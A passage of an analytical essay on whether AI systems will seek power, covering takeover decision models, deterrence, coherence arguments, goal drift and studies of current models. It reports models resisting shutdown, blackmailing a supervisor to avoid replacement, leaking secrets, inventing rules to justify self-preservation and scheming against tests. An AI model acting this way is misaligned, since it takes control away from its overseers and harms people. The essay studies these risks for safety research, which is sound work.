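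Training with MONA can keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low score, so training with MONA would not have rewarded it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks from those systems were still limited.

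Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee short-term goals. Developers choose the discount factor that training uses, but the system may learn goals that cover a different period. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only one incentive, and that a model with a character of its own might still pursue plans that training didn't encourage. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that interprets "harmlessness" as applying to harm in the distant future, although nobody intended that.

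Commercial pressure may push toward longer horizons. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith expected developers to have reasons to train models on long tasks, and suggested that training on shorter ones might be a fairly simple way to reduce the risk of scheming. According to Hubinger, developers had hardly begun training on long tasks in late 2025, but the startup and wholesale simulations of 2026 show growing interest in it. Neither simulation measures how far ahead the models' own goals extend.

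A long task doesn't have to produce a goal with no time limit. Carlsmith mentions helping a company grow over five years as a task that needs a fairly long horizon, but he sees no strong commercial argument for AI that cares about the indefinite future. Five years might still be enough for a very capable system to gain power and use it.

### What the agent could lose

A patient agent may still have too much to lose by seeking power. Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and even then she would have to move abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her current life, wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and fears failure.

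Suppose an agent values successfully seeking power at 1, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about getting there, failure at 0, and cooperation at c, somewhere in between. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so seeking power is worth more to the agent than cooperating only when p is greater than c.

An agent with c at 0.7 needs a better than 70% chance of success to try taking power, while one with c at 0.05 needs a little over 5%. If both have a 30% chance, the first will cooperate and the second will try to take power. Both would be better off with power, so the usefulness claim is true of both, but the pursuit claim is true only of the second.

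The value of c depends on both how good cooperation is and how bad failure would be. Suppose success is worth 100 to each agent and failure 0, while cooperation is worth 70 to one and 5 to the other. If developers could make failure worth −100, the thresholds would rise from 70% to 85% and from 5% to 52.5%. Deterrence most affects the agent that gets little from cooperating, because it had almost nothing to lose before.

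Deterrence stops working when success is almost certain. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover makes most sense for a system that could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system wouldn't need to worry about failure and could probably find a method it didn't mind using, so a slight preference for having power would be enough. This agrees with Tarsney's result that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents, but someone still has to show that an AI would be in such a strong position.

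### Goals that modest means can satisfy

Some goals make c high because cooperation already provides most of what the agent wants. Suppose R units of resources give an agent a satisfaction of R/(R + 1). Nine units give it 0.9, and no amount can give it more than 1. If the agent can get nine units by cooperating, and a failed attempt to take more would leave it with nothing, it needs more than a 90% chance of success to prefer the attempt.

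An agent that values every unit equally behaves very differently. If it could have 9 units by cooperating or 9 million by taking over, it should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is better than one in a million. So we can't predict what risks an agent will take to get resources just from knowing that it wants them. We also need to know how quickly extra resources lose their value to it.

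Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes putting this into practice. If an AI wants high scores, for example, developers could give it a high score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. They could choose a reward that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the best outcome they could easily provide. The AI would then have little reason to take over to get high scores.

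The arrangement depends on the AI trusting developers to keep paying. If it is certain they will, it needs a better than 99% chance of success before a takeover is worthwhile. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, the threshold falls to about 0.99 × 0.5 = 49.5%. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. In the proposal's own test of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to GiveDirectly with a $5 bonus.

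In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single unsatisfied preference is enough to make an AI want more resources. People don't hoard oxygen once they have enough, but someone who also wants to improve the world can always use more resources. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could spend resources making sure the car was red and nobody would ever repaint it. An AI with many goals is more likely to have at least one that it can never fully satisfy.

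This is a good reason to expect an AI to accept more resources when there is no downside, but a much weaker reason to expect it to risk what it already has. If an AI is 99.9% satisfied and would lose everything in a failed takeover, it should try only if its chance of failure is below 0.1%. An AI with many goals may always have something left to want, but it also has more to lose if the attempt fails.

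The danger returns if a failed attempt wouldn't threaten what the AI already has, or if the AI is almost sure to succeed. Redwood Research warns that if 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and the other 10% is ambitious, satisfying the 90% may leave the AI acting mostly on its ambitions. The AI would still fear getting caught, because its other preferences would then no longer be satisfied. Redwood Research doesn't expect this fear to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity.

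Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an AI with limited wants could still harm people. It might want only a few solar systems' worth of resources, but it would start with Earth's. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival. A goal should therefore count as "satisfiable" only if the AI can get enough resources without displacing anyone.

### Goals that include a dislike of taking power

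An agent might dislike taking power or breaking rules even when doing so would help with everything else it wants. But as Tarsney noted, someone who knows nothing about the agent has to treat an attraction to power as just as likely as a dislike of it, so the agent might still be more likely to choose power.

Suppose, for example, that power is worth 1 unit more to an agent than the alternative, before counting any value the agent places on power itself. This additional value is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 3 units. The agent will seek power if the additional value is above −1, which has a probability of two-thirds.

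Developers shape these feelings through training, though. They can penalize models for using access they weren't given and reward them for asking permission. If such training lowers the whole range by 2 units, to between −5 and 1, only a third of agents seek power. Tarsney's point is correct for someone who knows nothing about the agent, but people who know how developers trained it have evidence he deliberately leaves out.

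Training meant to make an AI averse to taking power may instead make it averse to getting caught. Ngo and colleagues warned that penalties can teach a system to hide the power it takes. An AI that dislikes taking power will hold back even when nobody is watching, whereas one that dislikes getting caught will hold back only when someone might be. The two behave identically under close supervision, so the usual training can't distinguish them.

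The content of the aversion matters too. An AI that wanted to minimize rule-breaking in the world might break one rule to prevent ten other violations, while an AI that only refused to break rules itself would not. An AI that refuses to lie or steal could still gain enormous power by honest trade, and a very capable system would have many such routes. An aversion to ruling over people would block all of these routes, because it concerns the result rather than the method.

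Developers can't avoid the problem by making an AI dislike every kind of power. As Carlsmith notes, an AI that runs a company has to seek some kinds, such as more customers and a larger budget. It needs to recognize which kinds its developers would object to, including in situations they didn't foresee. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply to a new case.

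An aversion also has to be strong enough. If an agent values disempowering people at −10, that will stop it from doing so for a gain of 5 but not for a gain of 500. Thorstad calls this danger "rapid swamping". An AI's aversion would hold only if it outweighed the largest gain the AI could make by disempowering people, and few tests offer a gain that large.

### Rivals, trade and detection

An AI's chance of taking over depends on what other AI systems exist. Carlsmith thinks it is disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over alone, especially if AI improves very quickly, but he doesn't consider this obvious. By then, slightly weaker systems might have spent a long time improving computer security and looking for signs of misbehavior, and other companies would probably have powerful systems too.

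These systems protect people only if they don't join other AIs in seeking power. Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that cooperate because they want the same thing from AIs that make a deal because each expects to gain. An AI could also approve another's suspicious behavior without communicating with it, because each could predict what the other would do. AIs that never cooperate could still disempower people if each separately stopped following instructions.

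Rivals can also make an AI less willing to wait. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.7 to an AI as long as nobody else takes over. If the AI thinks a rival has a 60% chance of taking over and leaving it with nothing, cooperation is worth only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A takeover attempt with a 40% chance of success is now worthwhile, although the AI's goals haven't changed.

Trade weakens the reason to seek power by giving an AI a way to get what it wants without a fight. Suppose an AI and the people opposing it each have a 50% chance of winning a conflict that would destroy a fifth of all resources. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to it, while an even split is worth 0.5, so both sides do better by splitting.

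The people's position gets worse as the AI gets stronger. With a 99% chance of winning, the AI would reject any share below about 79%. If winning would also destroy only 1%, it would demand about 98%. Both sides also have to expect the agreement to last. An AI that will be much stronger next year may have little reason to keep a promise it made when it was weaker, unless it cares about keeping promises or someone can enforce them.

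Better detection lowers the chance of success directly. If an attempt would succeed 60% of the time without monitoring, and monitoring stops three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise work, the chance falls to 15%. An agent with c at 0.7 would be deterred even without monitoring. The drop to 15% also deters an agent with c at 0.3, but not one with c at 0.05. Developers can therefore manage with weaker monitoring if they have made cooperation attractive, and they can accept somewhat less satisfied systems if their monitoring is good. Carlsmith thinks work on AI safety has concentrated too much on perfect motives or perfect restrictions, when societies prevent crime with a mixture of moral education and police.

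### An incentive without a goal distribution

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to derive one incentive without saying anything about how likely different goals are. As long as people can stop an AI or change its goal, it risks losing part of what it could otherwise achieve. If there is a probability v that people will intervene, and an intervention would cost the AI L on average, the expected loss is

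d = v × L

Suppose an AI could expect to achieve 100 units of its goal without interference. If there is a 10% chance of an intervention that would reduce this by 80 units, it can expect to achieve only 92. Other things being equal, it could therefore expect to achieve more if people were less likely to intervene. This is true whether the units are paperclips, staples or digits of pi.

Clark describes the result as nearly true by definition, and its conditions are the most informative part. The goal has to take time and require the AI to keep running, and achieving it must not require human welfare. The AI also has to treat intervention purely as interference. If it expects human oversight to prevent mistakes that would lose it 10 units, oversight leaves it 2 units better off overall, and the incentive reverses. The same can happen if the AI is unsure what its goal should be and treats an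 attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has misunderstood.

An AI that wants people to flourish could still threaten human oversight. Killing everyone would defeat its purpose, but manipulating its overseers might not. Clark estimates that about 20,000 people at leading AI companies and their regulators could switch it off, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If a goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, harm to so few people barely affects the total. Clark concedes that this changes if the goal counts everyone as worse off when people lose control of the AI that affects their lives, or if it forbids manipulating even one overseer.

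The incentive doesn't determine what the AI will do. Clark compares accepting the risk with becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers, or removing them. The gain from each alternative to acceptance is

gain = q × Δ − cost − p × (d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, and Δ is how much of the expected loss it would recover. The last term covers the risk of provoking people, where p is the chance that the attempt triggers an intervention and d′ is the loss that intervention would cause.

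In the example, d is 8. Suppose an attempt to influence the overseers uses 1 unit and has a 50% chance of recovering 4. If it also has a 10% chance of provoking an intervention that raises the loss from 8 to 80, the AI expects to end up 6.2 units worse off by trying. If that chance is only 1%, it expects to gain 0.28. Removing people may be a bad choice even if it takes no resources and is certain to work, because the AI would lose the electricity, repairs and hardware that people provide. If those are worth more than 8 units to the AI, it is better off accepting the risk. This reason to keep people weakens as AI becomes able to supply those things itself.

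Clark also tested whether current AI models could work out the incentive themselves. He gave eight models only the premises and asked what followed from them, with ten attempts planned for each. Six reached the full conclusion in most of their attempts. The result shows that models can follow the argument when given its premises, but it doesn't show that any model has such a goal or would act on it.

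The derivation doesn't need a distribution over goals, but a forecast based on it does, because we need to know how likely training is to produce an AI that meets the derivation's conditions. Clark excludes AIs that look only a short way ahead, and AIs that stop once a result is good enough may also be exempt. Clark conjectures that trained systems will usually treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges that current evidence suggests otherwise.

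We also need to know the size of the incentive. If people have only a 0.1% chance of intervening, the expected loss in the example is 0.08 units, and hardly any action would be worth taking to avoid it. Clark accepts this limit, writing that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

The conditions suggest that developers could aim for an AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because such an AI has a reason of its own to keep them in charge. That reason would weaken as the AI got better at its work, because there would be fewer mistakes left to catch.

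## Systems without stable goals

Clark's derivation, like most of the arguments before it, assumes that an agent's goals stay the same over time. Gaining power usually takes many steps, and a system whose goals changed at each step would rarely finish. Omohundro expected that systems that can modify themselves would become more consistent, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful.

### The money pump

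Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and will pay $1 to exchange any drink for one it likes better. It starts with tea and $30. A trader gives it coffee for its tea, then cocoa for its coffee, then tea for its cocoa, and charges $1 each time. The agent now has tea and $27. After ten rounds it has tea and no money.

Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues that such preferences can make an agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even if it knew in advance which trades it would face.

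The coherence argument uses money pumps to predict that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, like the agents that Gallow and Tarsney study, because training or the AI itself will remove habits that waste resources. Some inconsistencies may be too hard for even a superintelligent system to remove, but Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that people wouldn't be able to see them, so the system would still look consistent to us.

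The step from avoiding waste to maximizing expected utility relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, it either prefers one or values them equally.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
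- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both options come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the risk of Z is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.

The agent with the drinks breaks the second condition.

### An agent that can't be pumped

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, points out that this theorem doesn't mention money pumps or losses. Showing that capable agents will meet the four conditions requires a separate argument for each, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

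Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a cello. If it valued them equally, it would prefer the violin with a dollar added to the cello. But it may find the two instruments so hard to compare that it still has no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No single scale of value can describe such an agent, because the violin with the dollar must score higher than the violin alone, and the cello can't have the same score as both.

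This agent looks easy to exploit. It has the violin and the dollar, and a trader offers it the cello for both. It has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers the violin alone for the cello, and the agent may accept again, which would leave it with its original violin but without the dollar.

The agent can refuse the second trade, though. Thornley's agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down the violin with the dollar, so it refuses the violin alone and keeps the cello. Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump aimed at the gaps in its preferences, even though the agent doesn't maximize expected utility. If its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

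Gaps don't remove every reason to seek power, since this agent would still rather have both instruments than one. But they can remove some. If an agent has a gap between staying on and being switched off, a small extra benefit from staying on won't make it prefer to resist.

### Is consistency worth the trouble?

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, questions whether developers or AI systems would remove every inconsistency in an AI's preferences. A money pump costs an agent nothing unless someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods to trade. Consistent agents also lose money to fraud, threats and better-informed traders, so an AI might protect itself better by learning finance than by making its preferences consistent. Maximizing expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world also takes an impractical amount of computation.

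Bales gives the example of a company board. Alice ranks product X first, then Y, then Z. Bob ranks Y first, then Z, then X, and Carol ranks Z first, then X, then Y. Majorities therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board's preferences are circular, like the agent's preferences for drinks, yet companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets.

The coherence argument is also weaker than it seems, because any behavior can count as maximizing expected utility. The agent with the drinks may simply like coffee at one o'clock, cocoa at two and tea at three, and think the variety is worth $1 an hour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the danger comes from agents that pursue goals, and that an agent can be consistent without pursuing any. A forecaster would still need to know whether the agent's utilities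 concern lasting results in the world, which depends on the goal distribution.

A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* treats the disadvantages of inconsistency as a pressure toward consistency, and Bales likewise expects this pressure to make AI more consistent, especially in situations it often meets. AI Impacts adds that the pressure acts only on systems whose choices could frustrate their own preferences. The pressure can exist without a clever trader to exploit the inconsistency. For example, a coding agent that adds a feature on Monday, removes it on Tuesday and adds it again on Wednesday is bad at its job, and its developers will train it not to do that.

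### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that smarter agents behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. To test it, he asked acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. One group ranked them by intelligence, and another by how well a single fixed goal could explain their behavior. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

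Only 11 people did the ranking, and they disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that a smart creature's behavior might look incoherent only because people don't understand its plans. And a system can become less coherent while getting better at achieving its goals. If it applies 80% of an ability of 10 to its goals, its effective ability is 8. If its ability grows to 100 and it applies only 40%, its effective ability is 40. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore recommends asking how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

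Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein had moved to Anthropic and helped to test the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same problem many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias, the systematic part of the error, measures how far the average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has a variance of 4 and no bias. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

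The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, adapting this formula to each task. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the random share of the error was larger where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same problem, the longer ones also had a larger random share, though they were about as accurate, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain the pattern. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

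Model size had no such consistent effect. Randomness accounted for a smaller share of larger Qwen3 models' errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones that share stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than to reach it reliably.

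Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that their measure, error-incoherence, has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. It is the share of error that is random, not the amount of random error. If a better model cuts squared bias from 0.1 to 0.001 and variance from 0.1 to 0.009, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, although the model is far more reliable.

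The post also says that the experiments on model size mostly showed no change or a fall in error-incoherence. One of the researchers replied that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise with intelligence. But those two were the 2023 survey and the small networks, so they provide little evidence about large language models. The researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and toned down their blog post. They still argued that a powerful model with mostly random errors would be safer, because copies of it would be less likely to pursue the same bad goal.

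The point about accidental goals is fair, but it leaves out two important cases. The first is a flawed training objective. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose training objectives they considered sound, and they say bias would come to dominate if the objective were flawed. For example, a model rewarded for cheating could learn to cheat very consistently. The second is a schemer that answers every test question correctly. The measure would not detect it because there would be no errors to split into bias and variance.

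### Longer tasks

The models in that study date from 2025, and the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to an estimate cited in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiment tested whether agents keep to a goal on a long task. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while receiving messages that urged it to favor companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept almost perfectly to the goal.

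Newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to maximizing profit. In another version, the instructions made cutting emissions a temporary means to later profit. GPT-4o-mini cut emissions for 32 steps and continued for ten more after it should have switched back. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable companies, but didn't sell the old investments.

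An agent can thus keep pursuing an instrumental goal after that goal has stopped being useful. Similarly, an agent instructed to build up a budget first and spend it later could keep accumulating resources when it should be spending them. Menon and colleagues also see a danger in agents that never drift, because such agents may be harder to correct.

Other failures on long tasks start suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do such tasks, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly finds that a failure begins at a single step and spreads through the rest of the run. Six strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, did badly when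 asked to find that step in records of other agents' work, especially on the longest runs.

These results complicate the comparison with industrial accidents. An agent's errors can vary randomly between runs but be consistent within each run. If an agent picks up a bad aim by chance at step 50 and keeps it until step 5,000, Hägele and colleagues' measure could count this as variance, even though anyone in the agent's way would see it persistently pursue one aim.

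### Mistakes in carrying out a plan

The effect of instability on power-seeking depends on what is unstable. Sometimes the goal is stable and only the execution is unreliable. An agent with a reason to seek power still has that reason if it makes mistakes, just as a chess player who blunders still wants to win. It continues to seek power but fails more often.

If each step of a 1,000-step plan has a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the plan, the plan succeeds 37% of the time. If the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, the success rate rises to 90%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes ways to measure reliability on long tasks, points out that real mistakes tend to cluster, because a confused agent usually stays confused. If the average number of mistakes stays the same, clustering means that more runs have none.

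Unreliable execution could still deter an agent that knows about it, at least until the agent learns to correct itself.

### Goals that change with the context

In other cases, the goal depends on the situation. Dubiński and colleagues' models, for example, misbehaved only when a question resembled their training data. Such a system seeks power only when the context brings out a goal that favors it, and whether it succeeds depends on how long that goal lasts.

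Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of wanting power on any given day, and a plan to gain power takes three days. If the days are independent, the chance that the agent wants power on all three is one in a million. If the desire instead has a 95% chance of lasting from each day to the next, the chance is about 0.9%. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of persistence is realistic, because an agent that reads a record of earlier work may adopt the aims it finds there.

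Some harmful actions take less than three days. If a million copies of a model are at work and one in 100,000 tries to copy itself to an outside server each day, there will be about ten attempts a day. Testing a few hundred copies would probably reveal no attempts.

### Motives that disagree

A system can also have several lasting motives that pull in different directions. Bales's example of a divided board suggests that this conflict doesn't make the system harmless. The board members, Alice, Bob and Carol, can't agree on a product, but all three would vote for a bigger budget. Similarly, a system still seeks power if power would help most of the motives that control its behavior, even if those motives have nothing else in common.

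How an AI with several motives acts depends partly on how they combine. If one member of a committee objects to taking money from pensioners, a majority can outvote her, but she can stop it if the decision must be unanimous. Concern for people could likewise restrain an AI if a single motive were enough to rule out an action.

Carlsmith discusses mixtures like this in *Scheming AIs*. He thinks it matters more whether a model has enough of a schemer's motives to hide its intentions in tests and support a takeover later than whether it has any trace of them. He also distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system keeps its goal separate from its general machinery for achieving goals, so training could replace the goal without changing the machinery. In a messy system, behavior comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and the system's goals are hard to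 separate from its abilities.

Carlsmith puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, but an experienced bond trader relies mostly on instinct and may do better that way than by calculating every trade. He expects AI systems of roughly human ability to be somewhat messy too. Being messy doesn't make these systems safe, since people are messy and many seek power.

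Messiness may make scheming harder, however. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work, while Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse because his compassion interferes. A messy schemer could have the same trouble with tasks it performs only as a means to power, and training would then favor a system that liked the tasks. A schemer also has to be ready to stop behaving well when it gets a chance to take power, which is difficult if its good behavior is mostly habit.

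### Could a messy system tidy itself up?

Some writers expect a capable AI to reflect on its tangled motives and turn them into a consistent goal. In Carlsmith's example, training gives a model various vague attractions to gold coins, and on reflection it decides that it really wants as many gold coins as possible over all time. Some people have come to care about the very distant future through similar reflection in moral philosophy. But Carlsmith doubts that this is typical. Many people never systematize their values, others do but still choose short-term goals, and it isn't clear that difficult work requires such reflection.

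A system may also have reasons not to make its preferences consistent. The agent with the drinks could break its circle of preferences by building a successor that prefers cocoa to tea. But Bales points out that such a successor would pay for exchanges its maker considers worse. In this case, it would pay $1 to swap tea for cocoa, even though the original agent prefers tea. The original agent might accept that to stop losing $3 a round, but not if it had never met a trader who could exploit it.

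Commenters on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* add that becoming consistent takes effort, which a powerful system might prefer to put into pursuing its existing goals. One of them suggests that the effort is most worthwhile for agents with unlimited goals, because they would gain the most from being consistent. If so, the systems most likely to make themselves consistent are also among those with the strongest reasons to seek power.

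Reflection could also settle on a harmless goal. If a model has a strong concern for people and a weak desire for resources, it might become consistent by dropping the desire for resources. The result depends on which motives training made strongest and on how the system resolves conflicts between them, and researchers know little about either. Sohl-Dickstein suggested watching for whether AI systems begin to grow more coherent as they grow more intelligent. If they do, he wrote, people should worry more about the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

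## Tests of power-seeking and shutdown avoidance in current models

If AI systems seek power because it helps with most goals, tests should find that current models from different companies seek similar kinds of power, even when working on unrelated tasks. They should also do so more often when power would help them.

A high rate of shutdown resistance in one test isn't enough to support the thesis, because resistance can have other causes. A model may resist because it is trying to obey an instruction to finish a task, because it is continuing what looks like a story about a rebellious AI, or because it misread its instructions. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If obedience is the cause, a clear order to put shutdown ahead of the task should end the resistance. If imitation is the cause, changing details that matter only to a story, such as the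 AI's name, should change the rate.

### A shutdown in the middle of a quiz

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a series of math problems. A model had to request each problem with a command, and partway through it learned that the next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

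These models had not been told that shutdown took priority over the math. When Schlatter and colleagues told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

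Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but used a stricter measure that counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply. When instructed to allow shutdown, the model complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. In most of the other runs, its written reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The researchers then specified that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else and that the way to allow it was to keep requesting problems. With these instructions, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. The models still complied every time when the instructions added that the models would be wiped and replaced.

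The absence of resistance in 1,000 runs suggests that the true rate in this setting is below about 0.3%. A strong desire to survive would have caused some resistance, at least when the model learned that it would be wiped. Misunderstanding and obedience to the task explain the results better than such a desire does.

Obedience to the task doesn't fully rule out instrumental convergence, though. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it can't play chess while it is off, and these models apparently resisted because they couldn't finish the math if they were shut down. In another version of the DeepMind test, shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time, as the thesis predicts when staying on is no longer useful.

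However, the models' goal came from the prompt, and a better prompt could override it. Developers who can reliably override goals this way have a simple way to control a system, but they have to anticipate each unwanted behavior or find a general instruction that covers them all. The quiz tested only one behavior, and it can't show how a model would treat the same instruction if training had given it a lasting goal of its own.

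Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer much about catastrophe. The quiz was a single task in which resisting shutdown harmed nobody, and only Grok 4 kept resisting often after a plain instruction to allow shutdown. I agree, but the differences between models are still informative. Shutdown hurt every model's chance of finishing the quiz equally, so the usefulness of resisting can't explain why Grok 4 needed a much firmer instruction than GPT-5 to stop.

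### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In the version of Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* that Thorstad describes, a model reads a company's fictional emails and learns that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic tested 16 models. Models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases, such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets to competitors, when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals.

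Anthropic also ran a version in which the model had no assigned goal and no conflict with the company, and its replacement would have the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail, which weakens the results' apparent support for the prediction that different models will seek similar things.

This result counts against simple obedience as an explanation, since nobody had given the models a task that required them to survive. It also fits the instrumental explanation poorly, because a model has no instrumental reason to stay if its successor will pursue the same goals more effectively. Some models expressed doubt that the successor had the same goals, which would give them such a reason. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented rules that permitted it. A model could write such things because it valued survival for its own sake, or because it was imitating an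 AI character in a thriller.

Anthropic later found evidence that models in these tests may be imitating fiction about AI. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario about sabotaging research and changed only the name of the AI. The model misbehaved much more often under other names than it did as Claude, even though sabotage would have been just as useful under any name. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when the model acted alone with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI.

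They then tried to change those expectations. Training a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This is weaker evidence of imitation than the change of name, because the stories might also give a model better values, which would reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

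Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical, in scenarios like those in the tests, reduced its average rate of misbehavior across three tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well.

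The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. The meaning of a zero depends on how the model was trained. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. They warn that training on the test can hide a problem without solving it.

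### Turning the tendency up and down

A short addition to a prompt can change the results as much as training does. InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written scenarios about matters such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and evading monitoring. It comes from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), which used it to compare models trained in different ways. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave the scenarios to six versions of the open model Qwen3 with one of two endings. One ending urged the model to complete its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other required openness and told it to accept being overruled. A second AI model judged how often the answers proposed or endorsed power-seeking:

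| Qwen3 version | Told to keep control | Told to accept being overruled |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, after pretraining only | 66% | 24% |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| 4B, trained for longer reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| 30B, after pretraining only | 60% | 25% |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
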